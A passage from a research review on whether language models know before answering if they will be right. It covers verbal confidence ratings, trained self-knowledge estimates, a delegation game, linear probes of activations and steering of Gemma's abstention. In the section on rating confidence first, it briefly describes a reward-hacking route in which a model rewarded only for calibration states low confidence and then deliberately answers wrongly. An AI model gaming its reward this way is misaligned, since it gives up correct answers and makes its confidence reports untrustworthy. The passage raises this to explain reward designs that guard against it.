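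Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) tracks only general difficulty. They compared two models with the same architecture but different training text on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the gaps are small, and most of its success could still come from difficulty that the two models share.

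A further test gave mixed results. When the researchers trained P(IK) on model B's record, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872, while starting from model A gave 0.846. When they trained it on A's record, the starting model made no difference.

These results don't show whether confidence is better before or after answering, because Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to produce P(IK) but obtained P(True) by prompting, and the two measure different things.

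### The same model, rated twice

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that models stated before and after answering. The study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and maths. Each model first saw a problem and, without attempting it, estimated its chance of solving it. It then received the problem again, answered it and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. The table gives results for the two commercial models and the largest open one.

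| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
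| Qwen3-32B | Factual | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Logic | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Maths | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Confidence ratings given after the answer usually separated right from wrong answers better than ratings given before it, though often only slightly. For the five open models, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in all 15 combinations of model and subject. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for an improvement is that all 15 results rose. The largest change was in Claude's maths ratings, which were no better than guessing before it answered. On logic, however, Claude's ratings separated right from wrong answers less well after it had answered.

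*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports the same comparison for the two commercial models, but it is not an independent replication. Of its 24 ECE and AUROC values on the English questions, 22 match the earlier paper's to two decimal places, even though it describes one dataset per subject and the earlier paper describes three. The mismatch that matters is Claude's ECE on logic after answering, which is 0.27 in the earlier paper and 0.472 in *Beyond Calibration*, so it is unclear whether answering made Claude's calibration on logic better or worse.

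The second paper adds 201 new questions about local events, written in Marathi by native speakers. The models' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they answered these questions correctly. GPT-5.4's AUROC rose from 0.52 before answering to 0.58 after, and Claude's from 0.56 to 0.62. Kale also examined 200 wrong answers. When the model had invented a fact, its average confidence was 0.84 before answering and still 0.76 afterwards.

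Trained estimators show a similar pattern. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes estimators that read Qwen3-8B's activations before or after it generates a response. The later estimate had a higher AUROC in both test domains (0.884 against 0.785, and 0.725 against 0.650). It took tens to hundreds of seconds because the model had to write its response first, while the earlier estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds.

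Kale's two verbal ratings differ in more than timing. In the first study, the prompt for the rating before the answer included an instruction to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and the ways it could fail. The prompt for the rating after the answer did not. The first rating may therefore depend more on how hard the problem looks. In the second study, Kale limited output to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions. An unfinished solution is an easy sign of failure, and the model could use it only for the later rating.

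### Two ratings with different targets

Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities could do worse before answering. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities:

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Confidence given before answering concerns the model's success rate over all the answers it might give, while confidence given afterwards concerns the answer it gave. Suppose a model samples its answers at random and gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. Its ideal ratings before answering are 0.9 and 0.5. These ratings have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.74, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same rating. The low AUROC results from random sampling and does not mean that the model lacks self-knowledge.

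This limit doesn't apply in the same way to Kale's experiments, which used greedy decoding, so a perfect first rating could in principle anticipate the answer. But the model gives that rating before doing the computation that produces the answer, and the later rating benefits from that computation.

Finlay and colleagues trained models to rate their confidence before and after answering, within one response, with a different target for each rating. If a model answers a question eight times and gets it right six times, the target for the first rating is 0.75 in all eight responses. The target for the second is 1 in the six correct responses and 0 in the two wrong ones. The reward for each rating is 1 − (p − t)², where p is the rating and t is its target. On a maths benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than with the best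 method that trained only one rating.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained only the rating given before the answer, again with the success rate as its target. The model writes its confidence in about ten tokens before it answers, early enough for the rating to guide whether it looks something up first. Training on maths alone reduced the expected calibration error of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

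Asking for confidence first also means that the rating can influence the answer, because both are part of the same text. A model rewarded only for accurate ratings could earn the reward by stating a low number and then giving a wrong answer. Finlay and colleagues therefore also reward correct answers. Li and colleagues do the same, but apply the calibration reward only to the rating's tokens and the correctness reward only to the answer's tokens. This removes the direct incentive to make answers fit the ratings, but the rating is still in the model's context when it answers. An accurate rating may therefore partly predict whether the answer will be correct and partly affect whether it is. Kale's procedure avoids this by asking for the answer in a separate prompt.

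### The delegate game

A verbal rating may also reflect what a model has learned about how people express doubt. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests whether a model acts on its confidence instead of asking it for a rating. In the delegate game, the model can answer each question or hand it to a teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, so the model can judge the teammate's ability. Delegating is a form of abstention, because the model withholds its own answer.

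Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on science and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. In a baseline test, the models had to answer every question. Ackerman recorded whether each answer was right and, where token probabilities were available, the entropy of the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. When allowed to delegate questions, a model that uses its confidence should delegate those on which its baseline entropy was high.

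A model could also do well by delegating questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, depending on the dataset, human difficulty ratings or the type of answer. For models whose probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The main result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the effects of the controls.

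The partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of the four question sets. When entropy replaced baseline correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy better tests whether a model uses its confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Even a correlation of 0.5, though, explains only a quarter of the variation left after the controls.

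Superficial signs of difficulty often influenced delegation at least as much as confidence did, and sometimes misled the models. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

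A model with a poor team score may still have a confidence signal but use the wrong threshold for answering. According to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely.

Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were that they would get each question right. These ratings were usually more closely related to superficial signs of difficulty, and less closely related to entropy, than the models' decisions in the game were. This is a reason to be cautious about the verbal ratings that Kale collected before models answered, which may reflect the question more than the model.

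The main game does not clearly show whether the model assesses its confidence before choosing an answer. In the multiple-choice version, the model writes either an answer letter or a letter for "delegate" in the same position, so the answers compete directly with delegation. If the logit for delegating were always 5, the model would answer when its best answer had a logit of 8 and delegate when it had a logit of 4. Its decisions would then follow its confidence even though no part of the model had assessed that confidence.

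To exclude this explanation, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first wrote only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it had chosen to answer. The correlation with entropy weakened but generally remained in the models tested. This is the best evidence from the game that confidence can guide a decision before the model writes an answer. However, the model had already read the question and could have chosen an answer internally before deciding whether to delegate.

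### Human judgements before and after answering

Kale calls the first rating a "feeling of knowing" and the second a "judgement of learning", two terms from research on human memory. The first term is reasonable, since people who can't recall a name often sense that they know it. The second is misleading, because a judgement of learning is a prediction people make while studying about how well they will remember the material later. The human equivalent of Kale's second rating is confidence in an answer already given.

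As in Kale's results, people's confidence ratings in Fleming and Daw's anagram data separated right from wrong answers better after the choice than before it, which their second-order model predicts. A language model that rates its answer in a new prompt resembles the rater in the second-order model, because it is given the answer but not the internal state that produced it. But the same network reads the same question both times, so its answers and ratings are likely to share many errors.

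Human studies don't settle what a first rating measures either, because a person can silently answer the question before rating their confidence. The delegate game also has no human benchmark, and Ackerman recommends running comparable studies with people. Ackerman suspects, based on introspection, that people find it easier to tell whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem. The models showed no such difference.

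### Separating the answer from the extra computation

A rating may improve after the answer because the answer's content helps. With "Michael Sugeno" written out, the model might more easily detect that the name doesn't fit the award. The improvement could also come from the extra tokens, which give the model more positions at which to compute, whatever they contain. Comparing only the two ratings, as Kale does, can't distinguish these explanations.

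A better experiment would fix the model's answer in advance, keep the wording of the rating request as similar as possible, and vary only the text between the question and that request. Every rating would then be scored against the same answer.

| Text before the rating request | What an improvement over the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question alone | (starting point) |
| The question and meaningless filler as long as the answer | Extra computation helps |
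| The question and the answer, presented as the user's | The answer's content helps |
| The question and the answer, presented as the model's own | Treating the answer as its own helps |

The last two rows follow *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which places the same answer in either the user's or the assistant's message. That comparison matters because a model may favour an answer simply for being its own.

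The filler condition works best for short answers. Filler gives the model more positions, but unlike written reasoning, it can't feed the result of one step back into the first layer for the next step. For long solutions, the experiment would need another condition that shows the final answer without the reasoning. A lack of improvement with filler would also be hard to interpret, since the model may never have learned to use such tokens.

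A different test is needed to find out whether the first rating depends on an answer that has already formed. Ackerman's second game suggests that it could. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked them to choose a different one. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to answer again, and none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested explained the difference. These models seem able to use an answer they have not written down, so a first rating could draw on one too.

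Repeated sampling could help test whether the confidence a model reports before answering reflects its chance of being right or the strength of its leading answer. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 40% of samples. On the first question, the other 60% of its answers are all the same wrong name. On the second, they are split evenly among six wrong names. A rating that estimates the chance of success should be 0.4 for both questions. A rating that reflects the strength of the leading answer should be higher for the first, where that answer is wrong but appears in 60% of samples. Across many such questions, an experimenter could measure which quantity better predicts the model's rating.

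## Reading confidence from activations before the first answer token

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look in them for confidence before the model writes anything, usually with a linear probe, instead of asking the model for a rating. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network to obtain P(IK), whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged, so any information it finds was already in the network.

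### Building a probe for future correctness

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model's state at the end of a question predicts if its answer will be right. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model an open question, such as which country the city of Hungerford is in, and store the residual stream at the question's last token.
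2. Let the model answer with greedy decoding, and label the stored activation "correct" or "incorrect".
3. Average the activations in each group. The difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is the correctness direction.
4. Score a new question by how far its activation h lies along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages: score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.
5. Compute the AUROC of these scores on new questions, first from the same dataset and then from others.

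Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it slightly on the "correct" side. The second number doesn't affect the score, because both groups have the same average on it.

The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so its calibration cannot be measured. The method is deliberately simple because a later layer could plausibly use information that lies along a single direction. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

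To choose a layer for each model, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia. Early layers predicted success poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These layer numbers are approximate, because the researchers sampled every second or fourth layer and performance was fairly flat after the midpoint. The best layer also depended on the task. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction predicted success at simple sums with an AUROC of 0.84 at layer 76 and 0.98 at layer 32.

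### From trivia to other questions

The table shows how well the direction from TriviaQA predicted correctness on each dataset. The sums are questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", and the word problems come from GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems.

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
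| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The direction usually predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did when they were asked for it. The clearest exception was Llama 3.3 70B on sums, where stated confidence reached 0.91. On every knowledge dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was no better than guessing.

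Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the failure on word problems as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning. The trivia direction worked well on sums, so arithmetic itself is not the obstacle. A model usually solves a word problem while writing the solution, so its state at the end of the question may contain little information about whether the solution will be correct. It does contain some, since directions computed from the word problems themselves classified about two-thirds of them correctly, apparently with right and wrong answers weighted equally, compared with half for the trivia direction. The direction that predicts success on word problems therefore seems to differ from the one that predicts success on trivia.

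Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to give an answer in a set format. These questions scored lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction therefore also measures confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low. But the lower scores partly result from their method, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. A cleaner test would compute the direction without those responses and then score them.

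In these responses, the model chooses an answer or abstains at the same point in the text. The probe's signal comes before that point, but it can't show whether a model that wrote "I don't know" had first chosen an answer and then withheld it.

### Internal Confidence

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, estimate confidence before the answer without training a probe. By query-level uncertainty they mean uncertainty about whether the model can answer a question at all, as opposed to whether a particular answer is right. They show the model the question and ask it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. The model never writes the reply. Instead, they take the logits of the two words at the last token of the prompt and convert them into a probability:

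P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

They then apply the same output step at other layers and tokens, much as the logit lens does, which gives a grid of P(Yes) values. Internal Confidence is a weighted average of this grid. The weights are centred on the last layer at the last token and decrease with distance in proportion to exp(−α × distance²), separately for layers and tokens.

Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments, which gives the last layer 72% of the layer weight, the layer before it 27%, and all the others about 1% together. The same proportions apply to tokens. The score therefore comes almost entirely from the last two layers at the last two tokens, although the method is meant to draw on many layers. For Llama-8B on word problems, the cell that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions was elsewhere, at layer 27 and an earlier token. Finding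 the best cell for each model would require labelled questions, which the method is designed to avoid.

The next table gives AUROCs for Internal Confidence and two simpler scores. One is P(Yes) at only the last layer and last token. The other is predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, which Chen and colleagues adapted so that it needs no answer.

| Model | Score | Trivia | Science questions | Word problems |
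|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.8B | Internal Confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3.8B | P(Yes), last cell | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3.8B | Predictive entropy | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B | Internal Confidence | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | P(Yes), last cell | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | Predictive entropy | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-14B | Internal Confidence | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
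| Qwen-14B | P(Yes), last cell | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-14B | Predictive entropy | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Averaging helped the two larger models and made almost no difference to the smallest. On word problems, predictive entropy roughly matched or beat Internal Confidence, so asking the model to assess itself added little there. Calibration was uneven, with Llama-8B's expected calibration error at 0.03 on word problems but 0.25 on trivia.

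The main advantage of the method is speed. On word problems with Qwen-14B, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that need a written answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. Chen and colleagues write that it also had the best AUROC in this comparison, at 0.668, but they report 0.685 for the probability of the full written answer. They acknowledge in their limitations that methods using the answer still perform better. A fast confidence estimate is useful for deciding whether to look something up or pass a question to a larger model, and for both uses they found thresholds that saved computation without reducing accuracy.

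Internal Confidence is closer to a verbal rating than to a passive probe, because the researchers ask the model to judge itself and read the judgement before the model writes it. This prompt is separate from the one in which the model answers, so the score precedes the answer only in the way that a rating from a separate prompt does.

### The state just before a multiple-choice answer

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B at the pre-answer token, the colon after "Answer:". Using activations from 1,999 questions, they fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the model's calibrated confidence and its later verbal rating. R² measures how much of the variation the probe predicts on questions it was not trained on. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

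At layer 37 of 62, the probe explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence (R² = 0.58) and 39% in verbal confidence (R² = 0.39). The paper's main text describes both values as peaks, but its supplement reports that R² for calibrated confidence kept rising to 0.74 at the final layer. R² for verbal confidence did peak between layers 37 and 40 and then declined.

The activations may contain information about confidence that the probe misses. The final layer's state determines all the logits, and calibrated confidence is a function of those logits, so a perfect decoder would reach an R² of 1 there. The linear probe reached only 0.74, partly because calibrated confidence depends on which option has the highest logit, and a linear function can't pick out the largest of four numbers. The probe may also account for part of the unexplained variance at earlier layers.

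Verbal and calibrated confidence were also partly separate. Adding the activations raised R² by 0.27 when predicting verbal confidence from calibrated confidence, and by 0.45 for the reverse prediction. Adding either measure to the activations to predict the other raised R² by at most 0.003. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are imperfect readouts of a richer representation of confidence at the colon.

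The verbal rating cannot be a direct readout of the activations before the answer, because the model gives the rating in a new prompt and only the chosen answer carries over from the first run. The probe shows that those activations share information with whatever produces the rating later. Some of that information may describe the question and its options, which appear in both prompts.

The activations contained a good deal of information about how confident Gemma would be, but that confidence was not a very accurate guide to whether its answer was right. Calibrated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe for correctness did no better, reaching only 0.59, at layer 50.

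Kumaran and colleagues also used the same activations to predict whether Gemma would abstain when it saw the question again with abstention as a fifth option. Calibrated and verbal confidence together predicted this with an AUROC of 0.72. After the researchers removed what those two measures could explain, the activations still predicted it with an AUROC of 0.77. This fell only to 0.75 when they also controlled for the full distribution over the four options, its entropy, and the gap between the top two options.

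The model's state before the answer therefore contains information that predicts a later abstention decision and that none of the confidence measures capture. Kumaran and colleagues do not establish what this information represents. It may be another aspect of confidence or how odd the list of options looks. The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option, so an odd list would be a reason to abstain even if the model clearly favoured one option.

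### Why the question alone predicted so little

The same probe failed at the last token of the question, before the options, where R² was slightly negative for both confidence measures at every layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also probed the last token of a question and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 on trivia. The experiments differ in several ways, which may explain why their results appear to conflict.

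The most important difference is the options. The award question would be easy if all three wrong options were as implausible as "Golden Gate", and harder if they were all researchers in the same field. The causal mask prevents the state before the options from reflecting what they are. Their order matters too. When Kumaran and colleagues rearranged the options, GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence on the same question varied.

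In the trivia experiments, by contrast, no options come between the question and the answer, so the last token of the question is also the last token before the model responds. The model may already be retrieving its answer there. In this way, the position is more like the colon in Gemma's prompt than the end of Gemma's question. The correctness signal comes before the written answer, but it could still depend on an answer that is forming.

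The probes also differed in what they predicted and how they were scored. One predicted whether an answer was right, and the other predicted a level of confidence, which can be high for wrong answers. A moderate AUROC can correspond to a very small R². If scores for two equally large groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.62 means that the scores explain only about 4% of the variance in group membership. Ridge regression on fewer than 2,000 questions could easily miss a signal that weak and produce a negative R².

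The question's last token does seem to have contained a weak signal. Kumaran and colleagues could still predict abstention from it with an AUROC of 0.62 after controlling for both confidence measures, and 0.60 after also controlling for difficulty, the question's meaning and how easily a search could find relevant information. A low R² for confidence therefore doesn't mean that the model had no early information relevant to abstaining.

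Finally, TriviaQA includes both famous and obscure facts, while Kumaran and colleagues used questions chosen to be hard. If nearly every question is obscure, familiarity varies less and is less useful for predicting success. Researchers could test these explanations by asking Gemma the same questions with and without answer options. If a probe at the last question token predicted success only without the options, they would be the main reason for the null result.

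### Which becomes readable first, the answer or the confidence?

A model may choose an answer before writing it, so a stricter test is to compare the signals for the answer and for confidence layer by layer at the same token. Studies of multiple-choice questions provide some evidence about when the answer forms.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* separates the layer that fixes the answer from the layers where it becomes visible. In one experiment, the researchers gave Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the same question twice, with the correct option listed under A in one run and B in the other. They copied the last token's state from one run into the other, one layer at a time. On a simple task about colours, this changed the letter the model produced at layer 24 but not at any earlier layer. They traced the effect to a single attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between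 tokens. In the logit lens, however, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29.

A model's answer can be determined a few layers before the logit lens shows it. This delay may also affect Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's Qwen results.

The answer's identity also seems to have two parts, position and symbol. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and the right label became dominant only at layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes its symbol, which matches the order that Wong and colleagues found. A test of whether confidence precedes "the answer" must therefore specify whether that means the position or the symbol.

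| What the researchers located | Model | Method | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the coming answer, open questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe, best layer | 14 of 32 |
| Correctness of the coming answer, open questions | Mistral 7B | Linear probe, best layer | 16 of 32 |
| Verbal confidence, multiple choice | Gemma 3 27B | Linear probe, best layer | 37 of 62 |
| Position of the chosen option | Olmo 7B Instruct | Activation patching | 24 of 32 |
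| Letter of the chosen option | Olmo 7B Instruct | Logit lens, largest rises | 26 and 29 of 32 |

These figures do not show that confidence forms before the answer, although it seems to come first when layers are expressed as fractions of the network's depth. The figures come from different models and tasks, and a trained probe can find information that the logit lens misses. A probe also starts working before the layer where it works best. The patching experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so they provide little evidence about the doubtful cases where confidence matters most.

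None of these studies tracks both the answer and the confidence through the layers of one model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) comes closer, describing two probes at every layer, one for the correct option and one for the option the model will choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. Adding a probe for confidence would allow a direct comparison between the answer and the confidence, although its results would need careful interpretation.

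### Why the order of two probes can mislead

In first-order accounts, the choice and the confidence both come from a single quantity d. If that is right and d builds up gradually from layer to layer, a probe at an early layer would recover only a noisy version of d. The table shows how well this reading would reveal the sign of d, which is the choice, and its size, which is the confidence. It assumes that d and the noise follow normal distributions centred on zero.

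| Correlation between the reading and d | Choice correctly identified | Variance in confidence explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 60% |

When the correlation is 0.5, the choice can be read well above the 50% expected by chance, but the confidence can hardly be read. An experimenter might conclude that the model chose first and evaluated its choice later, even though the choice and the confidence both come from a single quantity.

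If two options are equally common, a linear probe cannot recover confidence from a state that contains only d. When confidence is high, d is as likely to be strongly positive as strongly negative, so the size of d has no linear relationship with d. A similar but less strict limit applies with four options. The linear probe's success on Gemma therefore suggests that Gemma's activations contain more than a preference for one option. The extra information could be an explicit confidence signal or features of the questions and options that happen to correlate with high confidence.

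A better experiment would use one model and one set of four-option questions. Researchers would store activations from every layer at the pre-answer token and at the line break after the last option, where Wong and colleagues could already read the model's choice. They would then train one probe to identify the chosen option and another to distinguish high from low confidence.

Researchers could train the confidence probe on questions where the model chose option 1 or 2 and test it on questions where the model chose 3 or 4, so that the probe can't succeed merely by recognising the answer. They should report the answer probe's accuracy separately for high and low confidence, because activations carry a weaker signal of the chosen answer when the model only slightly favours it. They would also need to simulate a single quantity that forms gradually, as in the table above, and check whether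 confidence and the answer become decodable in an order that the simulation can't reproduce.

Activation patching could then locate the layers where the answer and confidence each take effect. To test the answer, researchers would copy activations between two versions of a question that list the options in a different order. To test confidence, they would keep the chosen option in the same place and change the wrong options, so that one version is harder but the model makes the same choice. If patching began to change confidence at an earlier layer than it changed the answer, the model would have something like a general estimate of success before making its choice. If it changed confidence only at a later layer, a separate evaluation of the chosen answer would be more plausible. If both changed at the same layer, a single quantity would be enough to explain them.

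### Topic, difficulty and familiarity

A probe may also predict correctness without measuring confidence, most simply by recognising topics on which the model tends to do well. To test this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers had no access to the activations of the models whose correctness they were predicting.

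On new trivia questions, the stronger text-only classifier, which combines many decision trees, reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 and outperformed the correctness direction for all six models. On other datasets, the direction usually did better. For sums, it reached 0.78 to 0.86, while the simpler text-only classifier, a logistic regression, scored between 0.34 and 0.53. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about the model's own competence that the text does not.

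Transfer from trivia to sums is good evidence that the classifier isn't only detecting topic. It is weaker evidence for self-knowledge, because the comparison with text embeddings changes both the source of the information and the kind of classifier. A more flexible classifier can pick up details of the trivia dataset that don't apply elsewhere, which could explain why the decision trees beat logistic regression on trivia but did worse on birth years, cities and medals. A fairer comparison would apply the difference-of-averages method used on the activations to the text embeddings.

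Even a signal that transfers could reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Researchers could check this by adapting the two-model comparison that Kadavath and colleagues ran for P(IK). They would test whether a probe on model A's activations predicts A's errors better than it predicts model B's. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) have transferred signals of this kind between models, which suggests that at least part of what probes detect is shared across models.

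The probe may instead measure how familiar the person or place in the question is. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, who was born in 1882. Milne's name presumably appeared often in the model's training data, even though the model got this fact wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also cite Ferrando and colleagues (2025), who found directions in small Gemma and Llama models that respond to known entities.

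Familiarity could also explain why the trivia direction did worst on medals among the knowledge datasets. A typical question asks which country won a gymnastics event at the 1948 Olympics. The sport, the games and the likely countries are all well known, so the difficulty lies in the particular combination. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of combining several facts, and the data do not distinguish between the two explanations. A direct test would ask the model several questions about the same person, only some of which it can answer. If the direction tracks familiarity rather than whether the model knows the answer, these questions would get similar scores.

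### Information that is present but unused

A probe can also find information in the activations that the model does not use when it answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, the probe for the correct option was consistently more accurate than the model's answers. The researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset, so some of this advantage may come from the probe learning regularities in how the correct options are written that play no part in the model's choice.

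The same can happen with confidence. Suppose a probe on a model's activations predicts an error, but the model gives the wrong answer and reports high confidence in it. The researchers would have a useful warning, but they could not say the model was unsure, because nothing in its behaviour depended on the signal. Wong and colleagues found an example involving the answer itself, an early trace of the chosen option.

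A failed probe is equally hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a nonlinear form, or the researchers may have had too few examples to find it. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's decisions change.

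## Changing internal confidence before the answer

In the third phase of their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence. The first two phases had asked the same questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. If confidence drives the decision to abstain, the model should abstain less when its confidence is raised and more when it is lowered.

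### Building a confidence vector

The prompt again offered abstention as option 5. Gemma replied with a single number, so it gave an answer or abstained at the same point, right after the colon in "Answer:". The researchers built a steering vector from activations at that colon and added it there, in five steps:

1. Run Gemma on one set of questions and store the residual stream at the colon for every layer.
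2. Keep the questions that Gemma answered correctly. For each, calculate the margin, which is the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of abstaining.
3. Take the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest. From each group, select 25 so that answers 1 to 4 are about equally common.
4. Subtract the average activation of the low-margin group from that of the high-margin group. The result is the high-confidence vector, and its negative is the low-confidence vector.
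5. Scale the vector to 3% of the residual stream's length at a given layer, multiply it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and add it at that layer while Gemma answers 500 other questions.

Using only correct answers keeps the vector from separating right answers from wrong ones, and balancing the options keeps it from encoding a particular number, such as "2". In the high-margin group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining on those questions.

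Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. The two steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40, and the effect was largest at layer 31 of 62.

As Gemma abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, but correct answers rose from about 20% to about 50% of all questions. Assuming Gemma kept the answers it had given under low-confidence steering, about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the answers it had withheld were only slightly worse than those it had given. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

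The two vectors had opposite effects on abstention, so it is unlikely that steering merely disrupted the model, which would probably have changed abstention in the same direction both times. The added vectors were also small, at most 6% of the residual stream's norm. However, Kumaran and colleagues compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, so it is unclear how much a random vector of the same size would have changed abstention.

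### The mediation analysis

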